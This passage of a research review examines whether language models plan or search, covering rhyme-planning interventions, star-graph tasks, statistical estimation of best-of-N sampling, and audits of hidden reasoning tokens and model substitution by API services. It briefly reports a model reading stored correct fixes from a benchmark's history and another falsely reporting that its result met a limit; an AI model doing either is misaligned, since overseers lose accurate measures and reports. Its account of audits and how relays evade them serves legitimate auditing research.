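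In Gemma 3 27B, changing the activations at the last word of the first line redirects the rhyme only up to about layer 30. From there on, changing the activations at the newline redirects it instead. Replacing the newline's activations at the most effective single layer redirected 63% of lines, and changing only what five attention heads carried from the last word to the newline redirected 57%. These figures come from only five pairs of poems, and the success rate at that layer ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs.

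Even in this model, the newline may encode only a rhyme sound rather than a particular word. Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme as a success. After one of their patches replaced "doom" with "dread", a model wrote "when suddenly they heard a creaking bed". It could have carried forward only "rhymes with dread" and chosen "bed" when it reached the end of the line.

Experiments on smaller models show how easily a test can misidentify where a model plans. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried six methods that add to or replace activations in Gemma 2 2B, and none produced the target rhyme. But steering with features from a transcoder raised the probability of the word "around" from about one in 20 million to 46%. The first version of the paper concluded that a plan existed which the other methods could not detect.

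In July 2026 Jacopin corrected this. The intervention had worked at the last token of the prompt, where the rhyme was the next word to be written, and had no effect at the newline. So the failure of the other methods is not evidence of a hidden plan. The correction doesn't contradict Maar and colleagues, because their steering acted on the word that sets the rhyme.

Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested the newline more fairly by letting models write the whole line. Injecting "around" at the newline in Gemma 2 2B made 703 of 720 lines begin with that word. A typical line was "Around the town, she went about", which kept the original rhyme by ending in "about". The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38, but many only repeated the injected word. Among lines where that word had not appeared before the end, the number fell from 20 to 4.

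This could still mean that the transcoder had supplied the wrong features, so Jacopin also ran a test without one. Jacopin took two poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line and copied the newline's full activations from one to the other. The fourth line matched the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the change. The model matched the original rhyme in only about 28% of lines, which limits how large an effect could have been, but the test would have detected a shift of 1.4%. The newline's activations differed between the two poems, but the difference had no measurable effect on the rhyme.

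The table compares what happened when each team intervened at the line break.

| Study | Models | Change at the line break | Effect on the end of the next line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Inject features for one word | Ended with that word in 70% of cases |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1B to 32B | Add the average difference between two rhymes | Pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
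| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, 0.6B to 70B | Copy all activations from another poem | New rhyme in 67% of cases in Gemma 3 27B, at most 7% elsewhere |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B | Copy all activations from a nearly identical poem | New rhyme in 0.9% of cases, against 0.3% without the change |

Size alone does not explain the pattern, since Gemma 2 9B uses its newline while the larger Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B hardly do. The methods don't explain it either, since steering and patching both show the effect in Gemma 3 27B and little of it in the largest Qwen3 model. The architecture or the training data may matter, but these studies did not vary them separately. The Haiku results also concern a particular word, while the Gemma results concern a rhyme.

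### Finding a path without writing it down

Writing a couplet is a weak test of search, because many rhymes work and a model can take the first that fits. Finding a route through a network is a stronger test, because a wrong first step can lead to a dead end.

Eberle, Mcgee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call for systematic research into the algorithms that language models learn, with a case study on search. They begin with candidate algorithms and check them against the model's attention patterns and internal activations. In graph navigation, for example, a model running breadth-first search should represent the nodes in a different order from one running depth-first search. A model that had stored the route would not need to represent the wrong turns.

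*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) studies how models find paths through star graphs in a single pass, with no written reasoning. In each graph, several branches of equal length lead out from a central point, and the model must find the one that leads to a given target. Training rewards only the right answer, so the model has to discover its own method. Both small transformers trained from scratch and large pretrained models discovered strategies with more steps than earlier work had suggested.

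They still fell well short of what such networks can do with more help in training. In earlier research, small transformers learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly when trained on a curriculum, which introduces harder problems gradually. A model may therefore fail on a long path because it did not learn the method in training, even if the network is capable of carrying it out.

Success on a star graph doesn't prove that a model searched. If the graph has five branches, a guess at the centre will be right 20% of the time, but working back from the target requires no guessing, because each point has only one neighbour closer to the centre. Following the links backwards is a short rule that solves every star graph without comparing routes. A test for search would need graphs that also branch on the way back from the target, so that starting from either end requires a choice.

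### From one future word to several compared

The couplet about the carrot comes closest to search, because two candidates were active at once and suppressing one led the model to choose the other. But a simple rule could produce the same result. The word "carrot" might add activity to "rabbit", the sound of "grab it" might add activity to both "rabbit" and "habit", and the model would choose the more active word. Lindsey and colleagues expected this kind of improvisation at the end of the line, but a short rule can also choose the word at the beginning.

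If a model searches for a good line, its score for each candidate end word should depend on how well a line could end with that word. An experimenter could test this by holding the first line fixed and changing only how hard each end word is to reach. For example, a very short second line leaves little room to prepare for an unusual word. If the model takes this into account, the word's activity should fall at the line break, before the model writes the second line. If the model chooses by association alone, the word should stay active until the line runs out of room. The experiment would need many poems and several kinds of restriction, because a single instruction might favour one of the words by association.

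The next step would be to find the activity that represents this score and change it without touching the features for the words themselves. Making "rabbit" look hard to reach should lead the model to choose "habit", and making it look easy should reverse the choice. Changing randomly chosen features with the same strength should not have this effect. This comparison matters because Jacopin found that random features also had their greatest effect at the last token of the prompt, so the location of the peak was not evidence of anything specific to rhyme.

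The objection raised about Leela's chess moves would apply even to a successful swap, because weakening one candidate strengthens the others even if the model never compares them. Suppressing only "rabbit" would be even weaker evidence, because "habit" would take over whether the model scored it by considering a possible line or only by the sound of "grab it".

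## Sampling and hidden reasoning: inferring inference-time search from answers

The experiments on rhyme depended on reading and changing a model's activations, but most users see only the finished answer. The service may have first generated many answers and kept the best, or the model may have written thousands of words of hidden reasoning. Keeping the best of several answers is a search. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, calls it "a Monte Carlo search for a high-reward output".

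### Estimating the number of samples

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N independent answers to one question, a second program scores them, and the service returns the highest-scoring answer. The score can represent human preference or, as *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes, correctness in mathematics and coding.

Suppose a user knows the scoring criterion and can also draw single answers from the same model. Let q be the fraction of single answers that score no higher than the one the service returned. For a single unselected answer, q is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N answers falls below a given q only if all N do, which has probability q^N. Differentiating gives the density:

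density of q = N q^(N−1)

For an observed q, this formula also gives the likelihood of each possible N. Its logarithm is ln N + (N − 1) ln q, which is highest where 1/N + ln q = 0. One answer therefore gives the estimate

N = −1/ln q

A commenter in an online discussion of Yudkowsky's optimization bits proposed the idea of assuming that something generated N options at random and kept the best, then asking how likely each value of N is.

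An answer that beats 94% of single samples gives an estimate of about 16 samples. One answer is weak evidence, because a single unselected sample does this well 6% of the time, and the best of 60 does no better about 2% of the time. With k answers, the estimate is −k divided by the sum of their ln q, where q is the fraction of single samples each answer beats. Its relative error is roughly 1/√k, or 10% for 100 answers.

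The average evidence per answer is also easy to work out. The likelihood ratio between N samples and one is N q^(N−1), and ln q averages −1/N when the service really draws N. The logarithm of the ratio therefore averages

ln N − (N − 1)/N

in nats, the natural-log counterpart of bits. For N = 16 this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats (2.6 bits). The mean quantile is N/(N + 1), here 16/17, or 94%. A typical answer multiplies the odds in favour of 16 samples over one by about six, so five answers typically bring them to nearly 10,000 to one. Yudkowsky's count would give the same answers 4.9 bits each on average, but it gives even unselected answers 1.4.

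### Repeated answers and right-or-wrong scores

The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that ln N − (N − 1)/N is only an upper limit when the model has a finite number of possible answers, although earlier papers had used it as an exact formula. If the model chooses between two equally likely answers, the evidence cannot average more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the service draws.

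For long answers, the correction hardly matters. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula overestimates by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. With N = 16 samples and no answer more likely than one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats.

When answers are scored only as right or wrong, a model that solves a problem 30% of the time will succeed 99.7% of the time if a perfect checker picks from 16 attempts. A correct answer then provides at most ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, of evidence for search over a single attempt. It is equally strong evidence for a better model that solves the problem on its first attempt.

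### A wrong criterion, a wrong baseline and a trained imitation

A provider's scoring program is usually private, so the user has to guess the criterion. Suppose the user's score and the provider's both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5. If the provider keeps the best of 16 candidates, the user's estimate of the number of candidates will settle at a little under 3 over many answers. With no correlation, it will settle at 1, the same as if the provider had made no selection.

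The provider's selection criterion may favor wrong answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano and Ishibashi, 2026) treats selection as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. If the scores of wrong answers vary enough, wrong answers can be selected more often as N, the number of sampled answers, grows, even though their average score is lower. A user who ranked answers by correctness would then see the service get worse and might conclude that it was sampling less.

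An error in the baseline can look like selection. Suppose the user takes single samples from an older model, and the service runs a newer one whose answers score two standard deviations higher on average. The user would estimate that the service picks each answer from about 10 draws, even though it draws only once. With enough answers, the user might notice that the quantiles do not follow the curve N q^(N−1). The number of reference samples also limits what the user can measure, since an answer that beats all of 100 reference samples could be the best of 100 draws or of 10,000.

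Checking the curve does not help if the provider trained the model on selected answers. *BOND* (2024) describes training a model so that its single answers follow the best-of-N distribution. If the training works perfectly, the answers are statistically identical to those of a service that samples and selects, so no number of answers can distinguish the two. Like the chess networks that learned from an engine, the model stores the results of earlier search.

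A service could also select answers both during training and at inference. If a model perfectly imitates the best of four baseline answers, drawing four answers from it and keeping the best by the same criterion gives the same distribution as the best of 16 baseline answers, because (q^4)^4 = q^16, where q is the probability that one baseline answer scores no higher than a given value. The estimate therefore measures all selection by that criterion since the baseline, during training and afterwards.

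### Testing which model is answering

A user who wants a reliable baseline first has to know which model the service is running. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares answers from a service with answers from a reference copy of the model. The test counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If answers match less often between the two sources than within each source, the models probably differ. Whoever runs the test sets the false-alarm rate, which is 5% in the paper.

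With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test usually detected models that providers had compressed to save money or changed to add a hidden watermark. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. The test gives little information about the cause of a difference, because it also detected a model after brief further training, and best-of-N sampling changes the distribution of answers too.

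Other tests rank a service's answers against those of a local reference model. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the reference model, then checks whether the ranks are uniform. This resembles the test of N = 1 against everything else, with a criterion based on the probability the reference model assigns to each token. The test requires those probabilities, which many companies don't publish.

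*KBF* (2026) instead asks questions near the limit of what a model knows, where models tend to disagree. It needs access to the official service for comparison. It caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a provider money and raised no false alarms in 16 control tests. With so few controls, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for honest differences in how services run the same model, which could otherwise cause false alarms. It scores answers with a local copy and can detect substitution even when a service replaces the model in only 10% of requests.

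### Auditing hidden reasoning

Many commercial models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The user pays for these tokens but sees at most a summary. According to *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025), the reasoning tokens often outnumber the tokens in the answer by more than ten to one. Audits of these token counts are usually meant to detect overcharging, but they are also relevant to estimating how much computation came before an answer.

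*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asks the provider to commit to its hidden reasoning. The provider turns each hidden token into a numerical fingerprint, then repeatedly hashes the fingerprints together to produce one short number. An auditor can request a few fingerprints and check that they belong to the committed set. Because a provider could pad the token count with irrelevant text, a second check tests whether samples of the reasoning are related to one another and to the answer.

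A hash-based audit depends on what the provider feeds into the hash. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* that cryptography offers little assurance when the provider controls the whole process. They train a model to estimate the number of hidden tokens from the question and the answer. The provider still has to release training examples that include the full reasoning, but it doesn't have to take part in each audit.

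This method estimates how long the model would normally reason before giving such an answer. If a model recalled the answer to a hard problem without reasoning, the estimate would probably still be thousands of tokens. The method is therefore better for checking a large bill for reasoning tokens than for determining how the model reached a particular answer.

*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tests for padded output without the provider's help. It adds an instruction or makes another change that should lengthen the output, then measures the effect. If the provider has already inflated the output in a similar way, the change should add little. Seven of 15 commercial services behaved as though they had inflated their output.

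*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) presents a newer test of whether relays deliver the reasoning effort a customer requested. Relays are third-party services that pass requests on to a model's provider. The auditor sends the same problem twice in random order, once at high effort and once at low. If the relay secretly runs both at low effort, each answer is equally likely to be the better one.

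The auditor keeps a running score, E, that starts at 1. After s wins for the high-effort answer in d pairs without a tie,

E = the integral of (1 + f)^s (1 − f)^(d−s) over f from 0 to 1

This is the average fortune of gamblers who bet every possible fraction f of their money on the high-effort answer each time. If the relay treats the two requests alike, the game is fair, and the average fortune reaches 20 with a probability of at most 1/20. The auditor can therefore stop as soon as it reaches 20, with an error rate of at most 5%. Seven wins in a row bring the average fortune to 31.9.

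A pass shows only that the relay treated high-effort and low-effort requests differently, though Zhang and colleagues take it as proof that the relay used the requested effort. A relay that reduced high effort to medium and low effort to none might preserve the gap and pass. Of 89 audits on seven commercial relays, 20 failed. In 11 of those, the relay appeared to run low-effort requests at a higher effort, which lets it charge for more tokens.

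| Method | What the auditor needs | Provider's help | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from the service and from a reference copy | None | 5% false alarms by design; median detection rate of 77.4% for altered models |
| *KBF* | Access to the official service | None | Caught 155 of 155 substitutions; no false alarms in 16 controls |
| *API-TAIL* | A local copy that can score answers | None | All 26 honest services passed; detects 10% substitution with a few hundred requests |
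| *CoIn* | Fingerprints of the hidden reasoning | In every audit | Caught up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but 40.1% when a tenth of the tokens were fake |
| Wang and colleagues | The question, the answer and training examples | To release the examples | Within 33% of the true length for 34% to 88% of answers, depending on subject and model |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two effort settings on one service | None | All honest services passed, as did 3.7% of those that reduced the effort |

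The first three methods test which model is answering, and the others test how much it wrote or how much effort it made, so none of them detects search itself.

### Response time

A fast answer rules out long sequential reasoning, but not parallel sampling. If a model generates 100 tokens a second, 15,000 tokens of reasoning take at least 150 seconds, so an answer that arrives after five seconds can't have followed that much reasoning. It could still be the best of 16 samples, because a provider can generate them in parallel in little more time than one takes.

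A slow answer is even weaker evidence, because the service may be busy or its operator may have added a delay. Zhang and colleagues built a relay that added such a delay. With Gemini 3 Flash, genuine high-effort answers took 34.1 seconds, and answers with secretly reduced effort took 7.6. The delay raised the latter to 31.6 seconds, so timing could no longer expose the relay, but the comparison of answers still did.

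Token counts are a more direct measure if the provider reports them honestly. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) describes a Claude Sonnet model at low effort that solved two problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with about ten billed tokens each. That leaves no room for written reasoning, so the model may have remembered the answers from its training data. It used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems at the same positions in the 2026 exam. Those problems may also have been harder, and Moon treats the increase as a sign of recall rather than proof.

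### What a larger reasoning budget buys

If a model does better with a larger reasoning budget, the extra computation probably contributed to the result. But for the strongest current models, the improvement can be hard to find. Zhang and colleagues could not audit 7 of the 27 models they tried. GPT-6 Astra at low effort solved the hardest problems in every family they tested. Claude Fable 5.2 still adjusts the length of its reasoning to the problem at low effort, and used 15,680 tokens to work out the digit sum of a 3,840-digit number. The only problems on which its performance differed between effort levels cost about $1.30 per pair of requests.

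A large gain may come from carrying out a fixed procedure more carefully. Gemini 4 Argon scored 1.00 at high effort and 0.10 at low effort when it had to list every winning move in Nim. In this game, two players take stones from heaps, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A move wins if the XOR of the heap sizes it leaves is 0, so a short rule solves a task that looks like a search through moves. With heaps of 8, 21, 33 and 61, the XOR is 1, so the winning moves are to take one stone from any heap with an odd number. A model can apply the rule without exploring any lines of play, and more tokens help it avoid arithmetic mistakes.

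The gain also changes over time. In four runs of the same test on Gemini 3 Flash between late October and late November 2026, the difference in accuracy between high and low effort ranged from 7 to 26 percentage points. Most of the variation was in low-effort accuracy.

A larger budget can also give a model more chances to look up an answer. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models at different effort levels. One of its benchmarks asks models to repair real software, and in the original version the project's history could contain the correct repair. GPT-5.6 Sol read that repair in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and in 75.0% at its highest setting. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the highest setting fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, so part of its original score probably came from finding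 a stored solution.

GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 terminal tasks at high reasoning effort and 73 at the next level up. At the higher level, it solved five tasks it had missed at high effort but missed eight it had solved. Each task ran only once per level, so chance could explain the difference. A user who sees one success at high effort can't tell whether the extra reasoning was necessary.

### Long reasoning without search

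Reasoning text can be long because the calculation is long. Finding the digit sum of a large number takes thousands of steps but involves no choice between alternatives. Zhang and colleagues found that some models use extra effort to check their steps, some to fill the space allowed, and some to consider more candidates.

Phrases such as "alternatively" or "wait" are an unreliable sign of search, because a model can write them and then repeat the same argument. Backtracking is better evidence if the model abandons one approach after a failed check and tries another.

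Sun, Kwon and colleagues counted a related behaviour, checking, in records of agents working at their lowest and highest effort levels. They had a language model label the agents' steps using 120 detailed categories, three of which cover planning a check, running it, and confirming that the result matches what the agent expected. The average number of these steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3 on the terminal tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 solved at both levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on those it failed at both. On the corrected software benchmark, all eight models checked more at their highest effort, whether they passed or failed.

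A model that checks a candidate is searching only if a failed check leads it to try another. The check may also use the wrong criterion. In one DNA design task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its result met a numerical limit, but the result did not meet that limit in the official test. The model passed the test at low effort.

Token counts can rule out some kinds of search. In one problem, Claude Fable 5.2 had to count the orderings of nine letters that met more than ten conditions. It got the answer wrong after about 11,000 tokens at low effort and right after about 22,000 at high effort. Nine letters have 362,880 orderings, so the model can't have written them all out. Both token counts are consistent with building orderings letter by letter and backtracking whenever one broke a condition, but also with using a counting formula.

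Telling whether the model searched or applied a short rule requires the full text of its reasoning, since a summary may leave out abandoned approaches. Even in the full text, a rejected candidate may have had no influence on the answer. With an open model, a researcher can test this by editing the reasoning so that the rejected candidate passes its check, and letting the model continue. If the model switches to that candidate, the written comparison affects its choice. If it still gives the original answer, that answer may have been determined before the model wrote the comparison.
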